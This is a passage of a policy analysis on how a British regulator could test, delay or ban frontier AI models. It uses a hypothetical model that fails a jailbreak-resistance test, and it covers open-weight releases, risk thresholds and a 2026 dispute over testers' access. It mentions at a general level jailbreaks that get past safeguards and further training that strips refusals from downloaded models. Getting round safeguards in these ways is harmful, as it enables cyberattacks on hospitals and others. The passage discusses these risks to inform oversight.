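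If the retest had succeeded after 30 hours, the regulator could have extended the order after a hearing. It could also have let Larch release Heron on the condition that the model not help with cybersecurity. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5, which passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. Testers would have to check that the jailbreak couldn't get around that restriction as well.

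Larch should be able to appeal from 18 February, and a tribunal should hear the appeal within a week. The tribunal could ask whether the regulator had applied its published threshold correctly and whether a milder order would have worked, without needing to decide whether Heron was safe.

### The same case with open weights

Suppose Larch instead plans to publish Heron's weights on 6 March. Anyone could then run the model without Larch's filters, monitoring or account bans, and could train it further to stop it from refusing. The 40-hour threshold would no longer be useful, because an attacker could remove the safeguards instead of having to break them.

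The testers would therefore ask what Heron could do without safeguards. Because it can help a novice break into a hospital network, the regulator would ban publication of the weights on 18 February. Larch could still offer Heron on its own servers on the dates in the table. The repair would make that service safer but would have no effect on a downloaded copy.

Larch could get the ban lifted by removing the dangerous ability from the model itself, if testers then failed to restore it with further training. The ban should also end if other freely available models gave the same help, because it would then restrict Larch without protecting hospitals. The regulator would need to review the ban every few months. Since open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, a ban might give hospitals just enough time to repair their systems.

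If Larch had published the weights before the test, a recall could remove them from the main download sites but not from private computers. The regulator might then help most by warning hospitals. The business committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as one of its ten gaps. The best argument for testing an open-weight model before release is that its weights can't be fully recalled afterward.

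The European Commission's ordinary powers mostly begin when a model reaches the market. An interim measure under Article 5(3) could in theory stop publication before then, but the Commission would need signs of an infringement by a developer that had not yet released the model, and it would be relying on its most disputable power.

A ban on releasing a model's weights harms researchers, who use open models to study how AI works, and small companies, which build products on them without paying a large developer. The regulator should therefore have to show that a model has a dangerous ability before imposing a ban, rather than assume that every capable model has one.

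### Who decides how much risk is too much?

Larch's case depends on the 40-hour threshold, and no government has agreed on one like it. SCL reports that the business committee's list of gaps starts with missing definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds. Amodei would leave the thresholds to an agency such as CAISI and suggests no values. Without agreed thresholds, a regulator might stop one model and allow another with the same weakness.

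California's legal definition of catastrophic risk is a starting point. According to CalMatters, it covers a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. Testers can't measure such an event directly, so someone has to choose a test result to stand for the risk. Once ministers had decided which harms were unacceptable, the regulator could set a measurable limit, such as the number of hours a safeguard must withstand attack.

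Any number would be partly arbitrary, because nothing changes suddenly between 39 and 41 hours, and a skilled team might break in ten hours what an average team breaks in 50. But a published limit lets developers prepare, and the regulator can revise it every year as attackers get better tools. For results close to the limit, the regulator could order a second test instead of a delay.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on an overall judgement of risk are subjective and therefore vulnerable to government malice or incompetence, though it says they would be ideal if the government applied them well. Measurable limits reduce the subjectivity, but officials would still have to choose which threats to test.

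### False alarms and lost benefits

Some orders restricting deployment will be wrong. Suppose a regulator tests 40 models a year, of which two are too dangerous to release. If its tests catch both but also flag 10% of the other 38, it will raise about six alarms, and four of them will be false. If a second team with the same error rate checks every alarm, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.4. This assumes the teams make unrelated mistakes, so they should not share graders or tools.

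Even a correct order can do harm by holding back something useful. The reported Fable 5 jailbreak involved finding and fixing software flaws, which defenders also need to do. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it cut off defenders as well as potential attackers. Limited release is often the best answer. In April Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences first, and in June the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to operators of critical infrastructure before the public got Fable 5 back.

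Vetting favors large companies, which can get on an approved list more easily than small hospitals or foreign researchers can. A regulator should publish its criteria and let a trusted body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, approve users in groups.

Sacks fears that a queue for approval would slow American companies "horribly" and let China win. He compares it with the slow US approval of drugs and aircraft. A short legal deadline would prevent most of this delay. If the regulator missed the deadline, its order would lapse. The countdown should pause while a developer withholds access or information.

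Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Heron's two-week delay would use up about 8% of a six-month lead, a noticeable loss but a small one if the alternative is a successful attack on hospitals. Repeated delays could matter more, which is another reason to start testing well before the planned release.

### Keeping politics out of stop orders

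A government could use a stop power against a company it disliked. The June order applied to Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That timing doesn't prove a political motive, and the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI kept its model available to partners that the administration had approved, while both of Anthropic's models were unavailable until the company reached an agreement with officials.

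Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says Amodei's plan depends too heavily on the regulator being trustworthy. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling it "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. His concern is reasonable, because an official who can shut down any frontier model has great power over an industry many people depend on.

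A law can divide the power to restrict deployment between a regulator that ministers can't easily dismiss, which would issue orders, and a tribunal, which could cancel them. The regulator should apply the same thresholds to every company and publish its reasons. Ministers should set general limits but have no say over particular models. If ministers have secret intelligence that a model is more dangerous than it appeared in testing, they could ask a judge to approve a short-term order in a closed hearing.

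Political pressure can also stop the regulator from restricting a dangerous model. A minister might want a favoured company to launch on time, and if the regulator made no order, there would be nothing to appeal. AISI should therefore be able to recommend a restriction formally, and the regulator should have to answer in writing within a few days. If the regulator refused, a parliamentary committee could read both documents in private and question the officials responsible.

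## Can a mandate bind developers based abroad?

Parliament can write a law that covers developers in the US and China, but a British regulator can enforce it only against companies that want something from Britain, such as customers, offices or government contracts. Even a willing company may have to refuse if its own government forbids it to share a model. To test the most sensitive American models, Britain therefore needs both a law and the US government's cooperation, which the events of autumn 2026 showed to be uncertain.

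### What Britain can use as leverage

The statute would have to state clearly that it covers foreign developers and model weights stored outside Britain, because British courts presume that Parliament legislates only for its own territory. In *KBR v Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the Supreme Court held that fraud investigators could not use a general power to make an American company produce documents it kept overseas, even though the company had British subsidiaries.

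Collecting a penalty from a company abroad is harder than imposing one. Britain's Online Safety Act covers foreign websites, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay. American courts don't normally enforce another country's fines. Frontier developers do far more business in Britain than 4chan does, so they have more to lose by refusing.

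The most valuable thing Britain can withhold from foreign developers is access to its market. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, suggests making transparency a condition of operating in the country, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Italy used similar leverage successfully in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, added privacy information and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later. But those changes took little work. In 2024 Meta decided to keep a new model out of the whole EU, a much larger market than Britain, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

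A developer could respond to a British testing rule by launching in Britain last, though it probably wouldn't leave the market altogether. If it earned £1.2 billion a year from British customers, a month's delay would cost it at most £100 million, and probably much less, because most customers would keep paying for the older model. British users would have to wait for the new model, and the test would come too late to protect them from people abroad who already had it. Britain also can't use market access to enforce testing of a model that nobody sells there, even though such a model can still do harm in Britain.

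Local offices give a regulator someone to question and assets to seize. The Online Safety Act also lets prosecutors charge senior managers who fail to ensure that their company answers Ofcom's requests, and an access law could copy this. It would work best against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The London staff of other American companies may have no control over the model weights, and a company could move its managers abroad to protect them from prosecution. The threat would have little effect on a Chinese laboratory with no British office.

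Ministers would not need a new Act to make testing a condition of public contracts. They could refuse to buy any model that AISI had not tested, and require suppliers to build only on tested models. But refusing an untested model could deprive the government of technology it needs. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand security weaknesses.

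Britain would have more influence in the long run if other countries depended on its technology. DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* sets out the government's case for this. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government had committed £1.6 billion to British AI companies and hardware. This spending may build bargaining power in particular areas, but it won't give Britain legal control over models developed in California.

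### The autumn 2026 access episode

AISI had unusual access until then. In April it was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also received Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper also reported that comparable US organisations had access and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift.

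Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter that September, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. In the passages The Tribune quotes, AISI neither blames the White House nor says that Anthropic refused a specific request.

A possible explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico relied on two unnamed people, one a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber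 Director, with the stated aim of securing American systems before partners got the models.

The next day a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither the companies nor the White House confirmed it. The British government said only that AISI was still working closely with the US and the developers, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Since officials on both sides gave the same account, the White House probably did make the request, though they described a delay rather than a permanent ban.

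The evidence that this request kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI is weaker. Politico reported that Anthropic "appears to have agreed". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access, which fits Politico's account, but it may have had its own reasons for withholding the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, called the news Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but Stan's retelling of Politico's report mentions only one withheld model.

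The senior US official also told Politico that the policy had been for the US to review "every new frontier model" first. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month, which would fit that policy if US testers saw the model first.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said Britain had spent weeks talking to the US government and developers to "retain" early access, including at a gathering of AI companies in Scotland and at the United Nations. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express points out, although many people took the announcement to mean that testing had resumed. The only model Narayan named belongs to Google, which was not one of the companies in Politico's report, so his speech doesn't show that AISI had received Mythos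 5.1 or OpenAI's newest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day loss of access. That is also the time between the British official's confirmation and Narayan's speech, so the figure may reflect the gap between two news stories rather than the length of a confirmed interruption.

### What would an access power have changed?

A British power to require access for testers would not have overcome the US export controls of June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the US directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a British order to admit AISI's testers would have required Anthropic to break American law. English courts can order a company to produce documents even if foreign law forbids it, after weighing the real risk of prosecution. But a company with its headquarters, staff and computers in the US would almost certainly obey the US government.

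The September request was different because, as far as the reports show, it had no legal force. If a statute had been in place, Anthropic could have replied that it had a legal duty to admit British testers, or asked the White House to let both countries test at once. The White House might then have turned its request into an order. RUSI warned in June that Washington could also compel what companies were offering voluntarily.

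The law might not have covered Mythos 5.1 anyway, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model to British customers. Parliament could close this gap by extending the law to every frontier model from any company that does business in Britain, but that would provoke Washington more than a rule limited to products on sale there. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that the US already treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

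Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew the opposite conclusion and called for compulsory testing, because an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". The EU's experience doesn't settle whether testing should be compulsory. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September but still lacked Mythos 5.1 a month after the Commission gained the power to demand access. But the Commission doesn't appear to have used that power, which normally applies only to models on the European market. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, which supports the case for keeping AISI separate from any British enforcer.

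A statute would at least have forced disclosure of the dispute, because it could require a developer to state in writing why it was refusing access and require the regulator to tell Parliament within days. Instead, the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, and MPs were having trouble even meeting AISI. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) records a complaint by the chair of the Commons business committee on 7 September that a request made in July had gone almost two months without confirmation.

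It could also reduce the conflict with Washington. If a foreign government wanted to review a model first, the British test could wait for up to 30 days, provided the developer also delayed the model's British release. If a foreign government had really banned the developer from giving access, the developer would be excused from doing so, but it still could not sell the untested model in Britain. This would protect British customers from some untested models but would sometimes leave them without the best models.

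### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an access order adds nothing, because AISI can download them. A recall can't remove the copies that other people have made. Britain could demand access before publication, but a Chinese developer with no British business could ignore the demand and publish anyway.

AISI can still test the model after its release. The government promised in February 2025 that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share the research with allies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). This work may be especially useful to the US, whose own review covers only closed models, according to unnamed people cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Testing at that stage can't stop criminals from using the model, but the results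 can show hospitals and banks which attacks to prepare for.

British law could also reach some of the businesses between the developer and the public. It could require a download site to remove a model after a serious finding, and a cloud company to stop running it for customers. Both duties would stop casual users more than determined ones, who could get a copy elsewhere. The law could also require a British company that builds a product on an open-weight model to use a tested version, add filters and watch for misuse. The company would need a new test if it trained the model further, since that can undo the original safeguards.

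Developers have tried to make open models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for models that handle proteins, but that further training might restore what the developer had left out. The method could make misuse harder without preventing it.

Washington's restrictions may make the problem worse. RUSI expects countries that fear losing American models to rely more on open-weight ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Nobody could cut off those countries' access to open-weight models, even to recall a dangerous version.

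### Accepting each other's test results

If Britain can't get access to a model, it could rely on American tests of it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested models together before, and AISI called their work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards a success. Accepting American tests would also spare developers from repeating similar tests in each country.

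Britain would need to know which version of a model CAISI had tested, what access CAISI had, what it tried and for how long. Britain would learn little about a model's biological risks from a ten-day test of whether it could attack American power stations. At present, Britain might not be able to check these details, because the June executive order uses a classified threshold to select models for review and the administration has not published the framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the signatories came from both left and right. It also reports British fears that only Washington would review frontier models.

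A common severity scale for weaknesses would make results easier to share. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. AISI could then learn how serious an American finding was without receiving the jailbreak itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, so governments should check that it doesn't understate faults in the companies' own products.

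A shared scale wouldn't lead everyone to the same decision. Anthropic considered the Fable 5 jailbreak minor, but the US government still imposed export controls. Britain should therefore be free to accept an American finding but still reach its own view of the risk.

### Networks, declarations and the Manchester Compact

Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China was not a founding member but has since formed a similar institute. The network has no power over developers, and an institute that gets a model under a confidentiality agreement can't pass it to the others. The network's joint exercises are still useful because countries are more likely to trust each other's results if they use the same methods.

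Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026). A developer can therefore decide that a test isn't appropriate and skip it without breaking its promise. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

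Burnham's Manchester Compact is more ambitious because the G20 includes both the US and China. He wants leaders to agree to it at their summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

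G20 declarations are not binding law, so each government would have to impose the promised tests on its own developers. That would solve the jurisdiction problem, because the US can compel OpenAI and China can compel DeepSeek far more easily than the UK can compel either. But Business Standard reports that Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", and because the G20 works by consensus, one opponent can block an agreement or keep it vague.

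A direct agreement with the US may be easier to reach. The Commons science committee complained that the government had no framework for technology partnerships and that even allies could cut Britain off, according to MLex. Britain could accept that Washington reviews American models first in return for access within a fixed number of days and a full account of the US tests. The US could benefit too, because CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to AP, and AISI's testers could find faults that the Americans had missed. The agreement would need to cover cases where Washington invokes national security, because Britain is most likely to lose access then.
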